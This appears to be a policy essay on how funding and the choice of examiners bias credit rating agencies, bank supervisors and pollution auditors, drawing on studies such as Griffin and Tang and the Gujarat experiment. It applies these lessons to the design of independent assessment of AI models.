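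A bank could redesign a CDO until enough of it earned an AAA rating, whereas an ordinary company can't do much about its debts and profits in the week before it sells a bond. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes the process. The agencies gave away their rating software, so the bank could usually predict the model's result before it asked for a rating. The bank then sent an outline of the deal to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passed it to an analytical manager. Their two groups decided whether to take the job.

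The agency's analysts next estimated how likely the assets in the pool were to default, how much investors would recover from each default, and how likely the assets were to default together. Often the bank had not yet bought everything in the pool, so the analysts worked from its plans. They simulated the pool thousands of times on a computer to estimate how often losses of each size would occur.

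For each grade, Fitch limited the chance that the pool's losses would exceed what the lower part of the CDO could absorb. For a seven-year AAA rating, the limit was 0.08 percent. If the pool had no more than a 0.08 percent chance of losing over 30 percent, for example, the lower part had to absorb losses of up to 30 percent, so the model allowed at most 70 percent of the CDO to be AAA. Fitch used a separate calculation to check that the pool's payments would arrive in time to pay the AAA investors, even in the worst of several scenarios.

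Small changes in the assumptions could have a large effect. Suppose two loans each have a 10 percent chance of default. The chance that both default is 1 percent if the defaults are unrelated, but 10 percent if both borrowers would default for the same reason, such as a nationwide fall in house prices. An agency that underestimates how often loans fail together will underestimate *x* and allow too large an AAA tranche.

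The bank and the agency could argue over these assumptions and redo the calculations. The bank usually needed an AAA rating for the top tranche, because the documents for many CDOs allowed the sale only if named agencies gave it that rating. If the bank and the agency couldn't agree, the bank could make the AAA tranche smaller and earn less from the deal, or pay the agency a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a provisional rating and hiring the one that gives the best. The rejected agencies received little or nothing for the work they had done.

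An agency that the issuer hasn't hired can still publish an "unsolicited" rating, which might embarrass a more generous rival. Langohr says all the issuer-paid agencies have published such ratings at some point. But banks sold CDOs privately, and outsiders had trouble finding out what was in them, so an agency that lost the business could not easily contradict the one that won it.

### Why one customer can matter so much

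Suppose an agency earns $500,000 for each rating, and a company selling a single bond wants a AAA rating it doesn't deserve. If the agency refuses, it loses at most $500,000. If it agrees, suppose it faces a 5 percent chance of a public failure that would cost it $20 million in later business. That is an expected loss of $1 million, so the agency does better by refusing.

Now suppose the customer is a bank that brings 40 deals a year, worth $20 million in fees, and one of them doesn't deserve AAA. If refusing that deal AAA creates a one in four chance that the bank will take all its business to a rival for a year, the refusal has an expected cost of $5 million. The expected cost of a public failure is still $1 million. The agency now does better by giving the bad deal AAA, although the fee for that deal hasn't changed. Darcy notes that the customers for mortgage ratings were much more concentrated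 than those for company bond ratings.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models three sources of conflict in credit ratings: agencies can attract business by understating risk, issuers can buy only the most favorable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. If every investor saw through inflated ratings, an issuer would gain little from buying one. In a 2009 version of the model, an agency inflates ratings more when more investors are trusting, or when it expects to lose less from damage to its reputation. Bolton and colleagues suggested that trusting investors are more common in a boom, so ratings may be least reliable when investors are buying the most.

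*Rating-Shopping* (Skreta and Veldkamp 2008) showed that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose 70 percent of a CDO deserves AAA, and three honest agencies estimate the figure at 66, 70 and 74 percent. They are right on average, but the bank selling the CDO hires the third agency, and investors see only the 74. For a simple security, the estimates might be 69, 70 and 71, and the bank would gain only one point by shopping. An issuer who can shop therefore prefers complicated products, because honest agencies disagree about them more.

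The two models imply different remedies. Fines and codes of conduct might stop an agency from deliberately favoring its customers, but they would not stop a bank from choosing the most optimistic of three honest opinions. Preventing that would require taking away the bank's choice or publishing all the opinions it received.

### The failure of the AAA ratings

Griffin and Tang had data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Measured by value, the agencies rated 84.1 percent of the CDO tranches AAA, compared with 11.6 percent of company bonds over the same years. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9 percent of the CDOs' original AAA ratings remained. CDOs backed by other securities, most of them built from mortgages, did worst, and the agencies had downgraded 78.6 percent of their AAA tranches.

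A terrible housing market could have caused this even if the agencies had done their best. Griffin and Tang therefore compared the size of each AAA tranche with the size allowed under the agency's own model. The model was fairly ordinary, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built. But the correlation between the model's results and the AAA tranche sizes the agency approved was only 0.49.

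The difference usually favored the bank. In 84 percent of cases, the agency approved a larger AAA tranche than its model calculated, and on average it added 12.1 percentage points. It added the most to deals with the smallest calculated AAA shares. In the bottom fifth of deals, the calculated share averaged 42.6 percent, and the agency approved 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, it added almost nothing.

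Some reasons for departing from the model were legitimate, such as insurance on the deal or a manager with a good record. Griffin and Tang tested several of these reasons and found that they did not explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions also had more downgrades later, which would be surprising if the agency had been correcting its model's mistakes.

The agency also applied its own default limits leniently. Before April 2007, only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches met its published limit for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. If the agency had followed its model and its published limits, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. Griffin and Tang estimate that investors would then have valued the 916 CDOs at about $86 billion less.

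This is strong evidence that the ratings were too generous by the agency's own standards. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because issuers paid for all the ratings, so there was no investor-paid group to compare them with. The SEC reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails but, Griffin and Tang note, found little beyond a few embarrassing ones.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* gives more direct evidence of the agencies' motive by examining how they responded to each other. AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If banks had simply been choosing the most optimistic of several honest opinions, the tranches with one rating should have been riskier, since a second agency had perhaps refused to rate them AAA. Each agency also went further beyond what its own model supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.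 This suggests that the agencies were matching their rivals to keep the business.

The evidence of simple ratings shopping is better for corporate bonds. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that companies tended to get new bonds rated by agencies that already viewed them favorably, especially if they used only one agency. They often delayed a less favorable rating until after they had sold the bonds. Investors partly adjusted for this by demanding more interest on the bonds with flattering ratings, which were also more likely to default.

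### Large customers and new rivals

The example of the bank with 40 deals suggests that large customers would get better ratings than small ones, and several studies found that they did. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, cite research by He, Qian and Strahan and by Efing and Hau, who found that agencies were more optimistic about securities from the large issuers that gave them the most business. Large issuers might have deserved some of that optimism, so the best tests compare different agencies' opinions of the same borrower.

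Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, compared the ratings that different agencies in India gave the same company. Rating agencies there also sell issuers other services, such as advice on managing risk, and a 2010 change in the law made them disclose the payments. Agencies that sold a company these services rated it 0.3 notches higher, on average, than agencies that rated it in the same year but sold it no other services. The gap grew with the amount the company paid for them.

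Baghai and Becker also found that, among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services from the agency defaulted more often over the next year, and default rates rose with the amount paid. This fits favoritism much better than the possibility that agencies knew the companies they advised better and had good reasons to trust them. The gap was also especially large near important thresholds such as BBB-, where one notch can decide whether regulated investors may buy a bond. Because the companies paid all the agencies for ratings, the study measures the effect of extra business, not the effect of the issuer-pays model as a whole.

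Credit ratings became less reliable as competition among agencies increased, even though a careful agency might have been expected to win investors' trust from a careless one. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. According to Darcy, Fitch's share of the market grew from about 10 percent in 1997 to roughly a third. As Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, became worse at predicting defaults, and corresponded less closely to the interest that investors demanded.

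Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disputed this. Ratings might have been higher for other reasons in the industries where Fitch had a larger market share. After accounting for differences between industries, Bae and colleagues found no relation between Fitch's market share and corporate bond ratings.

The case against competition is somewhat stronger for complicated securities. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* found that agencies that entered that market after the crisis gave higher ratings than the established ones. It also found signs that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained business. For company bonds, the effect of adding another issuer-paid agency is still disputed. A rival paid by investors may do more good. Herpfer and Maturana cite a 2014 study by Xia, which found that investor-paid ratings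 can discipline issuer-paid ones.

### Ratings after the crisis

The agencies have argued that their mistakes were confined to mortgage products, which were unusually complex. Herpfer and Maturana tested this on a much simpler product, bank loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, the Walt Disney Company arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on these terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year.

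Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when this cost was higher, although it should not affect their decisions if they consider only the risk of default. When the cost was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between cases), the chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower per quarter, or 26 percent of the average. The agencies were particularly reluctant to downgrade when their own rating would decide the interest rate and the borrower was potentially a more profitable client.

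Companies that expect to do well might choose these loans and so deserve fewer downgrades. To account for this, Herpfer and Maturana compared different periods of the same loan, when the terms were fixed but the cost of the next downgrade had changed. They also looked at companies hit by a sudden fall in commodity prices, which could hardly hide their troubles from the agencies. The result held in both cases. Rating shopping can't explain it either, because the downgrades came after the borrower had chosen its agency.

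The government had meanwhile sued S&P over its mortgage ratings, and S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion. Moody's later settled too, and both agencies renewed their commitment to accurate ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that the bias stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, with no sign that it weakened after the settlements. Large penalties years after the event apparently did little to change the agencies' ongoing incentive.

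### Bad models and poor judgment

Some of the failure had nothing to do with who paid the agencies. They did not check the information that banks gave them, and its quality was getting worse. Darcy reports that the share of borrowers with subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) who could not verify details such as their income or employment rose from 28.5 percent in 2001 to nearly 51 percent by 2006. An agency paid by investors would have made many of the same errors if it had used the same data and the same assumption that house prices would not fall nationwide.

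Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, goes further and argues that S&P was simply bad at its job. He tests this on the period from July 2007 to June 2009, when banks had almost stopped issuing subprime securities. Issuance of subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to zero in 2009, so S&P had no new subprime business to win with generous ratings and plenty of reason to repair its reputation.

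S&P's ratings stayed high anyway. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind the main subprime indexes would lose at least some of investors' money. S&P still rated a third of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade at the time, and all 257 eventually lost everything.

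Lucas concludes that only a lack of skill can explain these ratings, but S&P had other possible reasons to delay downgrades. Each downgrade amounted to an admission that the original rating had been wrong, and a bank that no longer sold mortgage securities could still need ratings for something else. Still, his test is a reminder that removing a bad incentive does not give an agency good analysts. He also thinks the incentives and the lack of skill are connected, because issuer-pays and the use of ratings in regulation had let S&P make money for decades without being good at analyzing credit.

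### Reputation as a restraint

The agencies' main defense has been that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them. Langohr explains that an agency's reputation is so valuable because a buyer can't judge a rating when it appears. A single default proves little, since even good ratings allow for some defaults. Investors can only compare large numbers of ratings with what later happened, so an agency needs many years to build a good record. According to Darcy, the consensus before the crisis was that conflicts of interest had not compromised the agencies.

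The same delay makes reputation a weak restraint on a new product. A CDO could earn an agency fees this year and fail several years later, when the people who rated it might have left. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, quotes an agency manager who hoped in 2006 that they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Lynch also doubts that investors can correct for inflated ratings on their own, even if agencies disclose their conflicts, and proposes public funding for some ratings.

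Reputation probably worked better for company bonds, where the agencies had long records and thousands of customers, none of whom mattered much. The Indian companies and the borrowers in Herpfer and Maturana's study had ordinary debts, but the agencies still favored some of them, though the bias was much smaller than in CDOs.

### When investors pay

Charging investors instead of issuers, as agencies once did and Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, does now, would not remove the pressure for high ratings, because many investors also want high ratings for the bonds they hold. An insurer, for example, earns more interest on a risky bond than on a safe one, and if an agency rates the risky bond generously, the insurer doesn't have to hold as much capital against it.

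Fazeli tested whether Egan-Jones gave such investors the ratings they wanted, using ratings of company bonds from 2013 to 2015. Among otherwise similar bonds, those that paid the most interest were the most likely to get a better rating from Egan-Jones. One would expect the opposite, because investors normally demand more interest on bonds they think are riskier. The pattern was strongest near the bottom of investment grade, where a better rating can help an insurer the most. Ratings from Moody's, which issuers pay, did not show this pattern.

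Egan-Jones may sometimes have disagreed honestly with the market about which bonds were risky. Fazeli also cites earlier research that found Egan-Jones quicker than Moody's to react to economic changes and more even-handed in responding to good and bad news. Investor-paid ratings can evidently be better than issuer-paid ones in some ways and biased in others.

An investor who has bet against a company would like its rating to fall. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official status, including a claim that it did not know which way its subscribers had bet. Its founder, who was also its main analyst, had learned of clients' positions at least three times. Tang, Peytcheva and Li recount the case in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* and describe an experiment in which graduate business students acted as analysts. The students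 gave a company higher ratings when they knew that an important client would profit from its success, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. The students were not professional analysts, but they showed this bias even though they had no real client to lose.

An AI evaluator could face the same problem if the companies that use AI models paid for it. A business that has built its products on a model would not want the evaluator to find a reason to withdraw that model.

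### How far the comparison with an AI regulator goes

The rating agencies, which critics of industry funding often cite, were vulnerable to pressure from issuers mostly because they had rivals. A bank could threaten to leave S&P because Moody's and Fitch would take the work. If only one public authority in a country could approve or halt an AI model, a developer could not shop there for the most lenient opinion or make the authority match a competitor's assumptions. It also could not stop paying, which was the power that mattered most in the example of the bank with 40 deals.

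An authority with legal powers could also demand internal records and punish companies that lied, whereas the rating agencies largely relied on what issuers told them. If a law fixed the authority's income in advance, as the FDA's fee law roughly does, refusing approval would not directly reduce that income.

The comparison is much closer for private auditors hired by developers, as Google proposes. A few developers would provide most of the auditors' work and would return every year. Honest experts also disagree about AI safety, so a developer could gain a lot by choosing the most optimistic auditor, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts. The Indian evidence is a reason to stop these auditors from also selling developers other services.

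Some of the lessons apply even to a sole public authority. If it had a published standard but could make exceptions, officials might make the largest exceptions for the weakest cases, as the rating agency in Griffin and Tang's study did. Leniency would also be harder to detect than it was in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs, and investors could see within a few years which ones had failed. An authority that judged a few dozen models a year would leave much less evidence, and most of the models it wrongly approved might do no visible harm.

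The ratings studies don't show whether payment alone would bias an authority that developers could not replace, because the companies that paid an agency could also choose another one next time. This was true in the 1970s, in India and in the CDO market.

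## Paying examiners without letting the examined choose them

American banks pay the agencies that supervise them and have some choice of agency. Before 2011, a large mortgage lender could hold a national bank charter under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or a savings bank charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Savings banks, or "thrifts", had to keep most of their assets in mortgage lending. Unlike the rating agencies, the OCC and the OTS were government agencies with full legal powers. But their funding came mainly from fees on the banks they supervised, and a bank that switched charters paid its fees to its new supervisor instead.

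### Countrywide changes its regulator

The OCC charged national banks mainly by asset size, according to GAO's *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006). The OTS charged thrifts twice a year based on their size, condition and complexity. Either agency would therefore lose much more fee revenue if a very large institution left than if a small one did.

In November 2006, Countrywide, the country's biggest mortgage lender, offered to join the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had just lost two of its largest thrifts. According to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), Citigroup had decided to move $174 billion of assets from thrift charters to its national bank, and Capital One was doing the same with most of its retail banking. Countrywide would bring $88.9 billion, about half of what Citigroup was moving out.

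Countrywide said it wanted one main regulator instead of two, and that the OTS's focus on housing suited its business. Others suspected it wanted gentler treatment. Six weeks earlier, the banking agencies had jointly issued stricter guidelines for unusual mortgages, and the industry expected the OTS to apply them most leniently. One thrift executive told American Banker that the OTS was "a little more relaxed". The OTS also had firmer legal authority to override state laws, and the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) mentions that national banks faced stricter capital guidelines.

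Countrywide had enough ordinary reasons to move that its choice doesn't prove it wanted a lenient regulator. But the OTS had an obvious reason to make itself attractive. UPI (2008), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the OTS competed with other regulators for the largest firms. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the Center for Responsible Lending, a campaign group, argued that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers and were reluctant to do anything that might make one leave.

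### Washington Mutual

The OTS's largest thrift was Washington Mutual, with $300 billion in assets. Senator Carl Levin led a Senate inquiry into its failure, and *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) put the bank's fees at 12 to 15 percent of the OTS's budget. If Washington Mutual had changed its charter, the OTS would have had to replace that income or make cuts.

According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender between 2004 and 2008. But the regulators did not discuss an enforcement action, even among themselves, until 2008. In 2004, for example, the OTS noticed that the bank paid its loan officers for the number of loans they made, not the quality. It closed the matter when the bank promised a new pay system. A year later, it found that the bank had not put the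 system in place as designed, and again asked it to fix the problem. The bank still had not done so in 2008.

The OTS also let Washington Mutual delay following the new mortgage guidelines. One of the bank's main products was a loan that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. Under the guidelines, banks were supposed to check that borrowers could afford the full payments, and Washington Mutual calculated that this would cut its lending on these loans by a third. By the bank's account of a meeting in October 2006, the OTS pointed out that the guidelines mostly used the word "should" rather than "must". Six months later, the OTS refused to let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal agency, check the bank's loan files for compliance.

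In a 2007 email, the OTS's director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". He later told the Senate that the phrase was a habit from working in Congress. In July 2008, Reich emailed the same executive to say that the OTS had decided the bank must sign a formal agreement to fix its problems, and apologized for sending bad news by email. He added that outsiders would probably be surprised that the bank wasn't already under such an agreement. The OTS took another two months to impose it, and the bank failed three weeks later.

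The Senate inquiry mainly blamed a culture of deference to the bank's managers, weak standards, and a habit of excusing risky lending while it was profitable. It was less certain about the fees, writing only that conflicts of interest "may have" made the OTS less willing to act.

The FDIC's behavior supports this caution. It insured Washington Mutual's deposits and would have kept doing so under a different charter, so it had much less to fear from the bank switching charters. Yet before 2008 it did not challenge the OTS's favorable rating of the bank. Its inspector general told the Senate there had been "a great reluctance" to act against a profitable bank. But the failure of a $300 billion bank could have emptied the FDIC's insurance fund, which held about $45 billion. When the losses came, the FDIC spent more than a month pressing the OTS to lower the bank's rating, then lowered it alone,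 and the OTS followed the same day.

The OCC was also funded by bank fees, but two of Washington Mutual's former chief risk officers, who had dealt with both agencies, testified that the OTS was more lenient. They had reason to shift some blame to the regulator. If they were right, fee funding alone does not make a regulator as weak as the OTS was. An agency that gets more than a tenth of its income from one bank, and has just lost others, is in a worse position than one with a greater number of large banks paying fees.

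Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis and, as HousingWire reported, required the OCC to absorb its work by July 2011. Large lenders then had one fewer regulator to choose from, but banks still pay the OCC and can switch between national and state charters.

### Do banks that pay more get gentler treatment?

One failed bank can't show whether fees affect supervision in general. Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, looked for a broader pattern. They argue that a regulator whose budget and salaries depend on fees has reason to go easier on the banks that pay the most, and they found that banks paying higher fees did face more lenient regulation. Because fees rise with size, it is hard for any such study to separate the effect of a bank's fee from the other effects of being large. A regulator may be more patient with a big bank because it has better lawyers,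 or because its failure would do more damage.

The finding matters for the dispute about AI because it concerns public agencies with legal powers. But banks can also change regulators, so it doesn't show what effect fees would have if the payer couldn't switch.

Agarwal and colleagues studied the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, which removes part of a bank's choice of examiner, and found that the state examiners were still more lenient. A fixed rotation stops a bank from avoiding strict examiners, but making the lenient ones stricter requires changing what examiners gain or lose by their reports.

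### The experiment in Gujarat

The field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed both who chose the auditors and the auditors' financial incentives. Since 1996, a court order had required the most polluting plants there to send the state pollution board a yearly audit based on three visits.

Under the old system, plants chose and paid their auditors, and nobody systematically checked the reports, though the other safeguards seemed strong. Audit teams needed qualifications and a new certificate from the board every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

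Duflo and colleagues measured how badly this worked by sending engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. Auditors under the old rules reported about 84 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only about 56 percent were. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent were. Auditors put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent in the engineers' measurements.

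For 2009 and 2010, half of the experiment's 473 plants came under the new rules, so their auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, roughly covered the cost of actually taking the samples. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees. The engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that readings might be repeated, but not at which plants.

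In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so tying pay to accuracy did not change the program's cost.

The gap between what auditors reported and what the engineers found shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 5, which is the 80 percent fall in false reports. Some cheating continued, as auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of the soot and dust readings as just below the limit, compared with the 14 percent that the engineers found there.

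Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the ones furthest above it.

Accurate reports frightened only the worst polluters because the pollution board was much more likely to threaten them. When its own inspectors found a reading slightly over the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power or water less than 10 percent of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

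### Which part did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so they could not measure how much each change contributed. That would have required a separate group of plants for each change, and 473 plants were too few.

They also doubted that some of the parts would work alone. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, auditors known for leniency would still have won more work. If the researchers had assigned auditors without checking their readings, a plant could have bribed whichever auditor arrived. If the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements, even an honest auditor would have struggled to take them.

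There is some evidence on the effects of the individual parts. Among plants under the new rules, reported pollution fell through the first year as they cleaned up. It then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors' bonuses for accuracy began, but did not jump in the other group. The simplest explanation is that some auditors had still been under-reporting pollution and then stopped. But the bonuses began for all these plants at once, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could have contributed.

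Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated auditors' readings at some plants under the old rules, where companies still chose and paid their auditors. The auditors they had recently checked there became more accurate. This evidence is tentative, but it suggests that checking can help even where nobody is willing to take the choice of auditor away from the company.

Higher pay alone probably did little. The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at their other clients, though they could have spent the extra money on audits at both. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the money and invented the readings as before.

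The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. About 30 percent of the plants in each group also filed no audit report in a typical year. Even a perfect system for assigning auditors doesn't help if a company never submits to an audit, so the law has to penalize refusal.

### A levy for the audit regulator

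The United States tried part of this approach for company accounts after the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC. It decides which firms may audit publicly traded companies, inspects samples of their audits, investigates misconduct and imposes fines.

The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, set roughly in proportion to their market value. A company owes the same amount whichever audit firm it uses and whatever the inspectors find. The audit firms supply little of the money, and a firm that resents a bad inspection can't switch to another inspector or cut the PCAOB's income.

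But the law still let each company choose and pay its own auditor. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea. Of the measures in the Gujarat experiment, Congress funded repeat measurement but left out assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a central pool.

Inspections like these are useful only if firms don't know which audits inspectors will check. In 2018, federal prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and partners at the audit firm KPMG over leaked lists of planned inspections, which had given KPMG a chance to tidy up the files beforehand. KPMG had hired some of the people involved from the PCAOB. The levy kept audit firms from influencing inspectors through the budget, but it could not stop them from offering inspectors jobs.

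The levy has not protected the PCAOB from political pressure either. Congress doesn't vote on the PCAOB's budget each year, but the SEC approves it and appoints the board. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have ended the levy and moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC. The Senate's rules for such bills barred the provision, so the PCAOB survived. That July, its chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. For 2026, the SEC approved a smaller budget and lower pay for board members.

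The PCAOB's experience therefore suggests only that a compulsory levy on many payers can fund inspectors for more than 20 years without giving the inspected firms control of the money, though whoever approves the budget can still cut it.

### The Franken amendment

In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board under the SEC to choose which credit rating agency first rated each new mortgage security or similar product. Investors would have held a majority of the board's seats. The board could have used a lottery, a rotation or some other method, as long as it ignored the issuer's preference. It would also have reviewed the agencies' past performance, so that accurate agencies could get more work.

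Issuers would still have paid for the ratings and could have bought more from agencies they chose, but they could not have avoided the first one. This would have ended the worst of rating shopping, because a bank could no longer have hidden a strict agency's opinion by hiring a generous one.

The House and Senate dropped the amendment from the final text of the Dodd-Frank Act and instead told the SEC to study the problem. If the SEC found assignment to be in the public interest, it was to set up Franken's system or a better one. In its December 2012 study, the SEC laid out the arguments on each side and recommended a public discussion with the interested parties. It held one in 2013 but did not go on to introduce assignment.

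Opponents argued that an agency sure of its share of the work would have less reason to do it well or improve its methods. Investors might treat a rating from an officially assigned agency as the government's own opinion, and reliance on official ratings had already been part of the problem before 2008. The board would also have had to judge which agencies were accurate, and it can take years to show that a rating was wrong. Some agencies also raised constitutional objections because they regard their ratings as speech.

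The SEC already had an alternative to assignment. Its rules required an issuer to give other agencies access to the information it gave the agency it had hired, so that the others could publish competing ratings. This was cheaper than assignment and left issuers free to choose which agency to hire, but the other agencies weren't paid for these ratings and rarely produced them.

Nobody tried Franken's system, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Outside their own experiment, the case for assigning auditors rests mostly on how badly the system has worked when the audited party chooses them.

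### Assignment, fixed pay and re-checking

The objection that assigned examiners will become lazy is serious. When auditors can't lose clients by being strict because a regulator assigns the work, they also have less reason to be thorough, since thoroughness won't win them clients. If the regulator assigns work at random, bad assessors get as much of it as good ones. Lucas complained that S&P was simply bad at analyzing mortgages, and that complaint would have applied just as much if a lottery had assigned S&P the work.

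A partial answer, tried in the second year in Gujarat, is to pay more for accuracy. This worked because the engineers could return to the same chimney about ten days later and measure the same pollutant. Franken's board would have waited years to learn which ratings were right, and a single recession could have made all the ratings look bad.

Evaluations of AI models fall between the two. Suppose an assessor reports that a model refused 95 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. A second team with access to the same model can repeat the test in days, and the regulator can reduce the first assessor's pay if the results don't match. But if the assessor concludes that the model is safe enough to release, repeating the tests won't show whether that conclusion is correct. A regulator could therefore use the Gujarat method for test results, but it would need another way to judge the assessor's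 reasoning. As the KPMG case shows, it would also have to keep secret the test questions and which models will be re-checked.

Assigning assessors is also harder when they are scarce. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms, and more wanted the work than the experiment could use. But few organizations can test the most capable AI models, and a new assessor needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an examiner has to learn a lot about each client. The AI Assessment Fund, with its fixed terms and pooled money, would allow such assignments. It would be closer to the Gujarat design than a plan that lets developers hire their own assessors, but it would need to add systematic re-checking.

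Of these features, pay for accuracy has the best evidence of an effect on its own. The evidence for re-checking alone is more tentative, but a regulator can't pay for accuracy without re-checking to measure it. The evidence for assignment and fixed pay is mainly for the whole package, though there is good reason to think re-checking would achieve less without them. When developers choose their assessors, an assessor is much more likely to lose a client over an unfavorable result than to have a particular test repeated.

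All of these measures make reports more honest, but they don't make anyone act on them. Examiners at the OTS honestly reported Washington Mutual's bad loans year after year, and their superiors did nothing effective. Even if an AI regulator assigned its assessors by lottery, paid them from a pool and re-checked their work, the officials who decide whether to halt a model might still depend on the developer's fees.

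## Whether public money protects a regulator better

Developers' fees might make officials lenient. The obvious alternative is to pay officials from taxes, but Thomas objected that Congress is too unreliable a source of funding.

People debating public funding often confuse who supplies a regulator's money with who decides how much it may spend. When companies pay but Congress sets the budget, as at the SEC, the companies can try to weaken the regulator by lobbying Congress. A regulator can also receive public money without a yearly vote by a legislature.

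| Regulator | Who pays | Who decides how much it may spend |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator, until 2008 | The two companies | Congress, every year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly nuclear plants and other licensees | Congress, every year |
| FDA | Taxpayers and industry, about half each | Congress, every year |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank | The bureau's director, up to a legal limit |
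| International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors | Member states | Member states, voting together |

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, who can then make more loans. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders owned them before 2008. By 2006 their debts and mortgage securities came to $4.3 trillion, more than the federal government owed the public, according to *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (2010).

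From 1992, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies paid for it, but it needed Congress's approval every year to spend the money. *Housing Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (Shear, 2008) compared OFHEO with the regulator of the Federal Home Loan Banks, 12 regional institutions that lend to other banks. Those institutions also paid for their regulator, but Congress did not vote on its budget.

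The annual vote kept OFHEO small at first. American Banker's *Given Opening, Housing Agency Regulator Makes Budget Pitch* describes an early director, Aida Alvarez, asking to add $857,000 to a $15 million budget to hire analysts and examiners. Members of Congress had balked at the same request before, although refusing it saved taxpayers nothing. Lockhart, who ran OFHEO from 2006, blamed the slow early growth on the companies' strong relationship with Congress, and thought it might have contributed to the accounting scandals that followed.

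In 2004, while OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the company tried to use the agency's budget against it. OFHEO (2006) reported that senior managers had directed Fannie Mae's lobbyists to get a clause into a spending bill that would cut the agency's money until it had a new director, and to get Congress to request an investigation of OFHEO by the housing department's inspector general. Senator Kit Bond, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of that department's budget, requested such an investigation twice that year. *Fannie, Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006) reported that his staff worked with the lobbyists to prepare for one of these requests in the spending bill.

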